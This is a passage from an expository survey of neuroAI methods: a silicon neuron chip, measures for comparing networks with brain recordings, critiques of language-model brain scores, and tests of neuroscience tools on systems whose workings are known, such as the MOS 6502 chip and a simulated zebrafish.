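$I_f$ represents the membrane voltage, and $I_{\text{app}}$ is the input. The term $S_f$ starts a spike by feeding the fast current back into itself, as sodium channels do in a cell. The slow current $I_s$ ends the spike. Meanwhile $S_s$, the counterpart of certain calcium channels, pushes towards another spike, until the very slow current $I_u$ has grown enough to end the burst. Increasing the strength of $S_s$ moves the neuron from single spikes to bursts, and increasing it further adds spikes to each burst.

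Mendolia and colleagues measured that transition on a chip with 16 of these neurons. They also found that firing rates rise with the input and that the chip's behaviour persists from 5 to 45 °C. They compare the chip with a living cell by showing an earlier recording from the thalamus above one from the chip, but give no score for how well the two agree. The chip's response below the firing threshold is much faster than the cell's. In the cell, the switch follows a drop in membrane voltage, while on the chip the experimenters change a control voltage. Tolerating heat is a clear advantage in a product, but if the living neuron changes its firing as it warms, a chip that doesn't is a worse match.

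Some of the published figures come from simulations rather than measurements of the chip. Mendolia and colleagues simulated the energy use of a revised design, 40 to 200 picojoules per spike, and explain that they could not measure it on the shared test chip. They also simulated the variation between neurons under identical settings, because each neuron on the first chip needed its own settings. Antipov (2026) reported the 40 to 200 picojoule figure as the neuron's energy use, without mentioning the simulation, in the news report *Ещё одна привилегия живого мозга досталась машинам. Кремниевый нейрон научился менять поведение* ("Another privilege of the living brain has gone to the machines. A silicon neuron has learned to change its behaviour").

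Unlike most of the memristor devices, this circuit has a mapping with several entries, in which each feedback term corresponds to a named type of ion channel. If $S_s$ plays the role of the calcium channels, then partly blocking those channels in a thalamic neuron should shorten its bursts spike by spike before they disappear, as turning down $S_s$ does on the chip. Mendolia and colleagues compare the transition with mathematical models of neurons, but they did not try the corresponding experiment on a living neuron.

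## Comparing internal activity

The silicon neuron has so few parts that its designers could say which ion channel each feedback term stands for. A network trained to recognise pictures has thousands of units, and nobody knows in advance which units correspond to which neurons. Researchers therefore give the network and an animal the same stimuli and measure how closely activity across a whole population of units matches activity across a population of neurons.

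### The procedure

Many later studies have copied the procedure that Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed two macaques 5,760 pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, at varied sizes and angles on cluttered backgrounds. Electrodes recorded activity at 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The network received the same pictures.

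For each recording site, they then looked for a weighted sum of the network's units that would reproduce the site's responses. If $x_i(s)$ is the activity of unit $i$ for stimulus $s$, the predicted response is

$$\hat y(s) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i\, x_i(s).$$

Researchers choose the weights on part of the data. With more units than stimuli, some set of weights will fit almost anything, so most studies now use *ridge regression*, which also penalises large weights. It minimises

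$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{training}} \left(y(s) - \hat y(s)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $y(s)$ is the recorded response and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The score comes from a held-out test on the remaining stimuli. It is either the correlation between predicted and recorded responses or

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{test}} \left(y(s) - \hat y(s)\right)^2}{\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{test}} \left(y(s) - \bar y\right)^2},$$

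where $\bar y$ is the average response in the training data. Guessing that average every time scores zero.

Random variation in a cell's responses keeps even a perfect model from a perfect score. To correct for this, researchers show each stimulus several times and split the repeats into two halves. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be a site's average responses in each half, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the predictions from mappings fitted to each half. The correction that Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, recommend is

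$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{Corr}(p_1, y_2)}{\sqrt{\text{Corr}(p_1, p_2) \times \text{Corr}(y_1, y_2)}}.$$

Suppose the predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.4, the two halves of the recordings with each other at 0.5, and the two sets of predictions at 0.9. The corrected score is $0.4/\sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.60$. (In practice they first adjust the two correlations under the root upwards, because each comes from only half the repeats.)

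### What each measure ignores

Regression is one of several common measures. Another, *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), involves no fitting. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher measures how differently the brain area responds to the two, for instance as the straight-line distance between the two patterns of activity. The researcher makes a table of these distances for the brain area and another for the network, and the score is the correlation between the tables. If both systems respond similarly to two faces and very differently to a face and a chair, they will score well even if their individual units behave differently.

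*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in 2019, also needs no fitting. Write the brain's responses as a table $X$ with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron, and the network's as a table $Y$ with a column for each unit. Shift every column so that its average is zero. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

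where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the root. The top of the fraction measures how strongly neurons and units vary together. The bottom scales the result so that identical tables score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

A tiny invented case shows how far these measures can disagree. A brain area has two neurons, $a$ and $b$. Relative to their averages, they respond to four pictures with (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Three networks see the same pictures:

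- The mixed network has two units, $a + b$ and $a - b$.
- The stretched network has two units, $3a$ and $b$.
- The crowded network has units $a$ and $b$, plus a third that responds to the four pictures with 3, −3, −3 and 3.

The last column of the table pairs each neuron with the single unit that matches it best. For the regression column, we assume the researcher has shown enough other pictures to find the right weights.

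| Network | Regression ($R^2$) | CKA | RSA | Best single unit (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Stretched | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Crowded | 1.00 | 0.16 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The crowded network gets the best possible score on regression and the worst possible on RSA. Regression gives the third unit a weight of zero. In RSA that unit dominates the distances, so the pairs of pictures that produce the most similar responses in the two neurons produce the most different responses in the network.

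Regression scores are unaffected by any reversible mixing or stretching of the units, or by anything extra that the network contains. CKA and this form of RSA are unaffected by rotations of the whole pattern and changes in its overall size, but uneven stretching does affect them. Scores from pairing single units don't depend on the units' order or scale, but mixing the units counts as a difference.

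Which of these differences matter depends on the claim. A neuron further along the pathway adds up weighted inputs, so it could extract $a$ from the mixed network as easily as from the brain. This is a fair reason to ignore linear mixing if the claim is about what information an area passes on, but not if it is about what particular cells do.

### From monkeys to language models

Yamins and colleagues scored thousands of small networks this way. Those that sorted the pictures into categories better also predicted IT activity better, with a correlation of 0.78 among networks optimised for sorting. They then built a larger network that sorted objects about as well as people do. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it best predicted activity in V4, which supplies most of IT's input.

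Only the network's final weights were tuned to brain recordings, so the match was a discovery. Object categories alone didn't explain it, because a hypothetical model given every object's category predicted IT activity significantly less well than the network did.

The network also came close to the noise ceiling on representational similarity. But Yamins and colleagues calculated that score from the fitted predictions of IT activity, not from the network's own units. Regression had already removed the kind of mismatch that gives the crowded network its −1, so the score was a less independent check than it sounds.

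In 2018 researchers set up Brain-Score.org, a website that ranks vision models on how well they match brains and behaviour, including whether they make the same errors as people. It came to list more than 200 of them and later added language models, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) applied the method to language in *The neural architecture of language*, testing 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. In one, people read short passages during functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain called voxels. In another, electrodes on the brain's surface recorded activity as people read sentences word by word. In the third, people listened to stories during fMRI.

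The best model overall was GPT2-XL, a 2019 network trained to predict the next word of a text. It reached close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on the passages and sentences, and 32 per cent on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language. Untrained networks with random weights also scored well above chance, which suggested to them that the architecture itself contributed to the match.

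The percentages are shares of a ceiling, which was a correlation of 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A model that explains everything explainable in the data scores 100 per cent, but it can still leave most of the recorded activity unexplained. On the sentences, a score of 100 per cent means a correlation of 0.17 with the electrode recordings, or about 3 per cent of the variance.

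### How flexible the mapping should be

A flexible mapping between a model and a brain can create a match by picking a few useful signals out of thousands and discarding the rest, while a strict one can hide a match by penalizing the model for differences that exist between any two brains. Pairing every unit with one neuron is about as strict as a mapping can be, and even two people's brains would fail it. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) points out that estimates of the number of neurons in the human neocortex differ between people by up to a factor of two.

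In 2021, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins accepted Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement and proposed counting only the mappings that neuroscientists already need between one animal and another. Neuroscientists treat a visual area as the same mechanism in two monkeys, although the neurons don't match one to one. Under a stricter standard, one monkey's brain would fail as a model of another's, while a looser standard would allow differences larger than any found between monkeys.

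This seems right as a minimum, but less convincing as a sufficient test. Two monkeys share ancestry, development and cell types, so when a simple mapping links their recordings, there is independent reason to think that similar machinery produced both. A network doesn't share these things with a monkey, so the same score is weaker evidence of similar machinery. And if animals of one species can do the same thing by different mechanisms, as degeneracy allows, a mapping loose enough to link those animals can't be used to tell the mechanisms apart.

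Thobani and colleagues turned the proposal into a method. They define the *inter-animal transform class* as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. They had no way to search every possible set, so they compared a handful of known methods. A good method should predict an area's activity from the same area in another animal, and it should also keep different areas apart. To measure both together, they calculated

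$$\text{specificity} = \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{same}}}{\max(d_{\text{other}}, d_{\text{same}})},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the average dissimilarity between one animal's area and the same area in other animals, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is its average dissimilarity from all other areas. With values of 0.2 and 0.8, specificity is 0.75. If a stricter method raises them to 0.7 and 0.9, specificity drops to 0.22. A very strict method can thus be worse at telling areas apart, because it makes everything look different from everything else.

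The researchers began with an artificial population made up of copies of a network that models the mouse's visual cortex. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Linear regression predicted a layer's activity in one copy from the same layer in another only moderately well, because of the networks' activation function. This function turns a unit's summed input into its output. The networks used $\ln(1 + e^x)$, which brings low inputs closer together. Inputs of −2 and −1 become 0.13 and 0.31, while 2 and 3 become 2.13 and 3.05.

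Before the activation function was applied, one copy's activity was close to a linear function of another's. Thobani and colleagues therefore built a mapping that undoes the activation function, applies a linear mapping and then reapplies the function. It predicted about as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples, and had higher specificity. *Soft matching*, a strict method that pairs individual units but allows for unequal numbers, did worse than linear regression on both prediction and specificity.

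Thobani and colleagues then compared the mappings on recordings from 31 mice that saw 118 stimuli. An approximate version of the new mapping again predicted better than linear regression, and soft matching again did worst. In fMRI data from people who viewed 1,000 pictures, ridge regression predicted best, and accounting for the activation function did not clearly improve predictions. The researchers suggest that fMRI may be too coarse to show the effect.

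Because any animal can be substituted for any other, Thobani and colleagues also require mapping in both directions. This changed the result for topographic networks, whose training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex do. These networks predicted human fMRI responses about as well as ordinary networks did, but their own activity was much easier to predict from the fMRI than that of ordinary networks. The two directions can give different results, as in the crowded network, whose units predict both neurons perfectly although neither neuron can predict the third unit. A real unit might also be unpredictable because nobody recorded the neurons that match it, a problem Thobani and colleagues leave to future work.

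They conclude that predicting well and identifying the mechanism don't conflict. Their results support this for telling one brain area or network layer from another. But an engineer usually wants to distinguish two mechanisms that might do the same job, which is harder, and their specificity measure doesn't test that. The next section covers checks on networks whose workings are already known, which come closer to testing that.

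### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues adapt Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. In their "NeuroAI Turing Test", a model's internal activity must pass for another animal's, and a model of a whole brain must match behaviour too. To set the pass mark, the researcher chooses a measure and calculates the distance between every pair of animals. The researcher then calculates the distance between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's are not systematically larger.

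Feather and colleagues report that models have reached about 90 per cent of the similarity between animals in macaque IT cortex and mouse visual cortex. Models remain far below that level in primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, and have not reached it for hearing or language. Feather and colleagues see the high scores as a reason to collect harder data, because a dataset that many models nearly pass can no longer distinguish between them.

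The pass mark is easier to meet with fewer animals, because a small study is less likely to find a significant difference. With three animals and a symmetric measure, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Even if all three of the model's distances were far larger than those between animals, a two-sided rank-sum test would give a p-value of 0.1, which is not significant at the usual level of 0.05. The model could then fail only on the requirement that its distances not be systematically larger. It would be better to state in advance how much larger they may be, and to require enough animals to show that the model stays within that limit.

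The test also lets the researcher choose the measure. Feather and colleagues see this as a strength, because each measure captures a different kind of similarity and no single one becomes a target to game. But readers learn little from a report that a model passed the NeuroAI Turing Test unless it names the measure. The crowded network, for example, would fail under RSA but pass under regression from network to brain.

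### Simpler explanations for language models' scores

All these standards assume that the score reflects the function under study. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption for language and reanalyses the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used.

How well a model appears to predict brain activity depends heavily on how the data are split. In the passage experiments, people read passages of three or four sentences, and each sentence yielded one brain measurement. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Measurements taken close together in time tend to be alike, whatever the text is about, so a model can use this similarity to predict the test measurements without representing any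 language.

To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no words. It gives each passage its own code and makes the codes of neighbouring sentences similar. With random splits, the baseline outscored GPT2-XL. When they kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test set, the pattern across GPT2-XL's layers reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best.

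They also measured how much of GPT2-XL's success simpler features could account for:

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

If GPT2-XL explains 4 per cent of the variance, the simple features 3.5 per cent and the two together 4.2 per cent, then GPT2-XL adds only 0.7 points to the simple features, and $\Omega$ is 82.5 per cent. With random splits, the wordless baseline accounted for 81.5 per cent of GPT2-XL's predictions in one passage experiment and 62.7 per cent in the other. With whole passages, where that baseline can predict nothing, they added other features one group at a time:

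| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed code for each word, whatever its context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense of each word (a mouse as animal or device) | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98.4 and 100 per cent of the model's match with brain activity. An untrained network still carries information about both, so this result removes most of the reason for thinking that the architecture is brain-like before training.

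Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the reanalysis to more than 40 models. Using 36 of the original models, they also retested whether models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. With contiguous splits, which keep passages, sentences and stories whole, this link was significant only when the analysis included the simplest models, which give each word a fixed code. Among models that take context into account, the link disappeared in all three datasets.

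The results also depended on how researchers summarised a network's activity over a sentence. Many studies use only the activity at the last word or punctuation mark. In the passage data, this method made models that read from left to right look significantly better than models that read in both directions in 51.1 per cent of comparisons. Other methods did so in fewer than 10 per cent.

Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these studies. The datasets are small, with five to ten people each, which may put large models at a disadvantage because they overfit more easily. A feature that tracks a word's position in the sentence may also partly track comprehension, because activity in the electrode data rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. Of the 28 studies on other datasets that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed, only one made the same mistake of using random splits.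 Several studies with longer stories and more data still find that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better.

The reanalysis therefore undermines a famous result, but it does not show that language models and brains have nothing in common. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) supports both parts of this conclusion. It used whole-brain recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French, and in all three languages the models predicted activity across a wide network of regions. But the best-predicting layers were not those expected under either of two popular theories. If prediction explained the match, brain scores should have followed how unexpected each word was, but they did not. They also did not follow how much each layer compresses its information.

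One remaining explanation is that brains and models both encode what words mean. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* raises the related possibility that learning to predict words leads a network to discover generally useful features of language, which a brain could also use without predicting anything. Either would produce a repeatable match in any language. The match would then be good evidence that the two systems hold some of the same information, but weak evidence that they process it in the same steps.

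## Trying the comparison methods on systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows exactly how a brain area works, so nobody can check whether a method is right when it shows that a network resembles one. But researchers can test the method by applying it to a *ground-truth system*, whose workings they already know, and seeing whether it correctly identifies those workings. Abu-Hassan and colleagues did this on a small scale when they fitted their equations to a chip whose settings they had chosen. Other researchers have tried neuroscience methods on a video-game chip, trained vision networks and a simulated fish.

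### Neuroscience's tools on a games chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, Atari's games console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator built from that wiring diagram gives the voltage on every wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording used it to run the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. (Nobody played them. The simulator was too slow and had no joystick.)

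Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The question is whether the standard tools of neuroscience would lead someone towards this explanation.

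Jonas and Kording used lesioning as one of their methods. They damaged each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) From these results, a researcher might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

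No transistor is specialised for a particular game. A transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, and any game that needs that job fails without it. An observer could make the same mistake about the carrying machine, which adds column by column. If two shops used it and the first sold only goods whose prices add up without a carry, breaking the part that carries would stop the till only in the second shop. Someone who knew nothing about arithmetic might conclude that the part was specialised for the second shop's goods.

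The lesions were also unusual because Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, which can do harm that removing it would not. Their test covered only the start of each game, so a transistor that a game needs only later would have counted as harmless. They think lesions would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, but they point out that neuroscientists can rarely make a brain do that either.

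The other tools returned a mixture of truths, half-truths and errors:

| Tool | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store a state and some that invert a signal | These roles exist, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves, which plot a transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | None of the five examples has a direct role in setting brightness |
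| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs but strong across the group, as in some recordings of neurons | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, with a brain-like spread of frequencies | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which asks whether one region's past helps predict another's future | The registers influence the accumulator (which holds results), but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
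| Dimensionality reduction, which summarised all the transistors in six signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but neither explains how the chip processes information |

The tools were of some use, since some of their answers were right and the wiring diagram made the whole simulation possible. Understanding has no numerical scale, so the experiment can't measure how far each tool fell short.

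Jonas and Kording also found that many of the chip's measurements looked surprisingly like a brain's, which may matter more for comparing an artificial mechanism with a biological one. An engineer who finds tuned units, regional rhythms and weak pairwise correlations in a circuit has very little evidence that it works like neural tissue, because a chip that runs Donkey Kong has them too.

### Known networks in place of the brain

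Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran a similar check on the scores that rank vision networks by how well they match brains. They had noticed that networks of very different designs get almost the same scores on Brain-Score. For three of the four visual areas they looked at, the standard deviation across networks was only about 0.02. Either the networks model those areas equally well, or the scores don't capture the differences in how well they do.

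To find out which, they replaced the brain recordings with activity from a network they knew. They used six architectures:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture.
- CORnet-S is recurrent, so some of its activity feeds back into earlier processing.
- ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and uses an operation called attention to decide how much each patch should affect the others.
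- MLP-Mixer-B/16 also uses patches, but alternates between mixing information across patches and mixing it across features.

Each of the six networks served as the target in turn, and all six were candidates each time. The candidate with the target's architecture had usually been trained from different random starting weights, as two animals of one species might differ, but for the Mixer it was an exact copy of the target. Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, showed the networks 3,200 pictures of objects, and added no noise. They estimated that real brain recordings cover the equivalent of 1 to 200 units per layer, so these conditions were far better than neuroscientists can expect.

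Regression, which predicts each target unit from a weighted sum of the candidate's units, gave the right architecture the highest score for most layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong architecture scored highest. When ResNet18 was the target, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest. A researcher who trusted that score would have concluded that a purely feedforward network contained feedback connections.

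The mistake is understandable, because a recurrent network that runs for several steps resembles a ResNet that uses the same weights in every layer. But ResNet18 doesn't share its weights across layers, and it matters whether real brains use feedback. Han and colleagues note that Kar and colleagues argued in 2019 for recurrent connections in the visual pathway, partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better. That conclusion may well be right, but the better predictions are weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

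Centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall pattern of activity without fitting weights, did better, giving the right architecture the top score every time. But some wrong architectures scored nearly as high, even when the right candidate was the exact copy of the Mixer. The right architecture led by a clear margin only when Han and colleagues used every unit in the target layer instead of 3,000.

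To measure how well a score separates right from wrong, they defined an *identifiability index*:

$$\text{index} = \frac{S_{\text{right}} - \bar S_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{right}} + \bar S_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the candidate that shares the target's architecture, and $\bar S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the others. If the right candidate scores 0.80 and the wrong ones average 0.60, the index is $0.20/1.40 \approx 0.14$. An index of zero means the right candidate scores no better than the wrong ones do on average.

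Because the index uses the average score of the wrong candidates, a positive index doesn't guarantee the right choice. Suppose the five wrong candidates score 0.82, 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.48. Their average is still 0.60 and the index is still 0.14, but a researcher who picks the highest-scoring candidate will choose the wrong network. The index is better for comparing experimental conditions than for deciding whether to trust a ranking.

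Han and colleagues used it to compare sets of pictures. Photographs and synthetic objects separated the architectures better than images of texture and noise did, and deeper layers were easier to identify than early ones. Brain-Score uses the texture and noise images for V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, but they gave no advantage even in early layers. That set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000, so its small size may partly explain why it did worse.

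Neuroscientists usually want to know whether the brain uses a broad kind of operation, such as convolution or attention, and rarely expect a candidate to match it in every detail. Han and colleagues therefore excluded the target's exact architecture from the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. The two families' scores overlapped for almost every layer. With kernel alignment, the difference between families was not significant for seven layers of ResNet34, a convolutional target, and seven layers of a transformer target. With regression, it was not significant for six layers of ResNet34 and one layer of the transformer.

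They also found that AlexNet predicts recordings from a monkey's brain about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. If even the right architecture scores no higher than that, a better architecture than AlexNet may have little room to get a higher regression score on the brain recordings.

### Adding human noise

Real data are noisy, which should make identification harder. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how much harder, using human choices instead of neural recordings. The choices came from an online experiment in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million of these choices, using a linear remapping of each model's features. Then they adjusted the randomness of each model's choices until those choices varied as much as people's do.

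Avitan and Golan had each of 20 models generate a set of artificial choices, then refitted all 20 to those choices from scratch and checked whether the model that had generated them predicted them best. It did so less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand choices, and less than 80 per cent of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would pick the right model 5 per cent of the time. The errors were systematic, as one model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly predicted other models' choices better than the models that had generated them.

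The remapping caused much of the trouble. It made all the models' answers more like the human ones, and models that it had changed a lot were hard to identify. When Avitan and Golan restricted the remapping, the models became easier to tell apart but predicted human choices less well.

Thobani and colleagues also began with known networks and found no such conflict, but they were telling layers and brain areas apart, not rival models fitted to the same data. Their result may not carry over to animals because, as they acknowledge, networks with different random starts may not vary in the way animals do. Avitan and Golan say that one can't predict from their figures how severe the problem is for neural recordings, which give many continuous values for each picture instead of a single choice.

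### A simulated fish

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) uses a ground-truth system that is closer to biology. It is a simulated zebrafish larva, 4 millimetres long, with a jointed body, two cameras for eyes and a neural circuit that draws on experiments with real larvae. When stripes drift past, the simulated fish turns and swims with them, as real larvae do to hold their position.

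Lueckmann and colleagues tried to recover the workings of 36 units in this circuit from their activity. Eight units in the early pretectum, a visual area, receive motion signals from the eyes and stay active for a while afterwards. They drive 24 units in the late pretectum, which combine the signals from both eyes and have no memory of their own. These drive four command units, which control how hard the fish swims and which way it turns.

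Each candidate was a program that predicted the activity of all 36 units one millisecond ahead. To test it, Lueckmann and colleagues ran it for 256 steps, feeding its predictions back in as input, and averaged the absolute error. Activity ranges from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range.

Before searching for candidates, they tested the true circuit. With its sensory input set to zero, it did worse than a baseline that they call "mean", which simply repeats each unit's last value. One early pretectal unit shows why. When the fish is resting, such a unit keeps 99 per cent of its activity from one millisecond to the next and gets the rest from its input. Suppose a steady stimulus holds it at 0.8. Without the input, the true equation predicts that its activity after $t$ milliseconds will be

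$$0.8 \times 0.99^{t},$$

which falls to about 0.06 by the end of the test. The average error is about 0.51. Repeating the last value gives 0.8 throughout, with no error at all.

The equation is correct but leaves out visual input, and the recording comes from a fish that is watching stripes. When Lueckmann and colleagues restored the sensory input, the true circuit's error dropped to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. A forecasting benchmark that withholds the input could therefore rank the real mechanism below a rule that contains no mechanism. The team sees a similar risk in its earlier benchmark, ZAPBench, which asks models to forecast recordings from a real larval zebrafish.

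With the input available, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote and revised up to 500 candidate programs. The search kept improving the programs with the lowest error on three patterns of moving stripes. A fourth pattern served as a held-out test. In a second search, the language model also received information about the circuit's structure, including a table of which early units connect to which late ones. The table left out how strong the connections were and whether they excited or inhibited.

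Lueckmann and colleagues then compared the programs with the true circuit in two ways. For connectivity, they measured, for every pair of units, how a small change in unit $j$ affects unit $i$ one step later, $\partial a_i(t+1)/\partial a_j(t)$. The connectivity error is the square root of the summed squared differences from the true values. For the impulse response, they switched on either one unit or all of them and compared how the activity died away.

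| Error | Best program without wiring | Best program with wiring | Median of top 50 without wiring | Median of top 50 with wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| New pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Impulse response at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The best program without the wiring was almost perfect on familiar patterns, but its error on the new one was about 2,800 times larger. It had largely failed to find the connections from the early to the late units, and instead predicted the late units from one another's previous activity, although they don't influence one another in the true circuit. This works with only three patterns because the late units' activity at one moment is a good guide to their activity at the next, but a new pattern breaks that regularity.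 The language model had been told that the final test would contain unfamiliar patterns, but the search rewarded only accuracy on familiar ones.

That program was an extreme case, with an error on the new pattern about 17 times the median for the top 50 programs from the same search. Comparing the best programs suggests that the wiring reduced this error about 500-fold, but comparing the medians suggests about 28-fold. The connectivity error is a more consistent measure, because it was high throughout the top 50 without the wiring, even though many of those programs handled the new pattern reasonably well. So good predictions under one new condition don't guarantee the right mechanism either.

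Given the wiring, the best program recovered which early connections excite and which inhibit, and roughly their relative strengths. This is encouraging for real brains, where a microscope can often show that a connection exists but not how strong it is.

But the language model received more than a wiring diagram. It was also told that the late units keep no memory of their own past, that each early unit has its own visual input, and that swimming switches the early units to a different way of updating. A microscope might reveal that the late units aren't connected to each other, but it wouldn't show whether a cell stays active through slow internal processes. Part of the improvement in the connectivity error came from these hints, because they ruled out the shortcut that the other search had used. The signs and strengths of the connections are better evidence, because the program had to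 work them out from activity. However, it had a complete, noiseless record of every unit, and Lueckmann and colleagues leave noisy and partial recordings to future work.

### How good a stand-in has to be

Many neuroscientists objected to the chip experiment. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). He pointed out that brains have spare circuits that can compensate for damage, respond differently from one occasion to the next, and rewire themselves as they learn. Evolution shaped brains over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip. In a brain "the software is the hardware", while a processor can run any program on the same hardware.

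The point about software is probably the best of these, because it gives a reason why lesion experiments might work better on brains. Every game uses the chip's general-purpose parts, so no transistor could have been specialised for Donkey Kong. If a brain's programs lie in its wiring, damage to some of the wiring may disrupt one program and spare the rest. Jonas and Kording similarly concede that tuning curves may suit brains better if brain areas are more specialised than regions of the chip, though they suspect that much of this specialisation is an illusion.

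Most of the other differences should make a brain harder to analyse than the chip. A brain's spare circuits can hide the effect of a lesion, and its variable responses add noise. The chip has one type of component and behaves identically every time, and the experimenter can measure everything in it. A method that fails on the chip may still work on a brain, but its defenders need to explain which feature of the brain would make it work.

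Lindsay (2022) generalises this reply in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. A stand-in only has to satisfy the assumptions of the tool under test. It doesn't have to work like a brain, just as a good tool should work on two species that solve a task in different ways. If a tool fails on a system that meets all its stated assumptions, people who still trust it on brains are relying on an unstated assumption, which they should state and test. Sejnowski's point about software can be tested this way, because a trained network also stores what it has learned in its connections. Lindsay accepts that some tools need a different stand-in. For instance, most artificial networks have no natural noise or electrical rhythms, so they are poorly suited to testing methods that analyse those.

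The objection is much weaker against Han and colleagues' experiment. Researchers do rank vision networks as models of the brain, and the experiment tested whether regression could pick the right one from such a list. If regression sometimes fails when the list contains the answer and the data have no noise, there is little reason to expect it to be more reliable when the data are noisy and none of the networks is right. Avitan and Golan call success in the easier case necessary but insufficient, because the brain's true mechanism is never on the list.

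Lindsay would go further and test the tools on trained networks whose procedures nobody has worked out. Researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. With an unexplained network, researchers would use the method to form a hypothesis about how the network works, predict the effect of disturbing a particular pattern of activity, and then disturb it.

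## Ablations and other interventions

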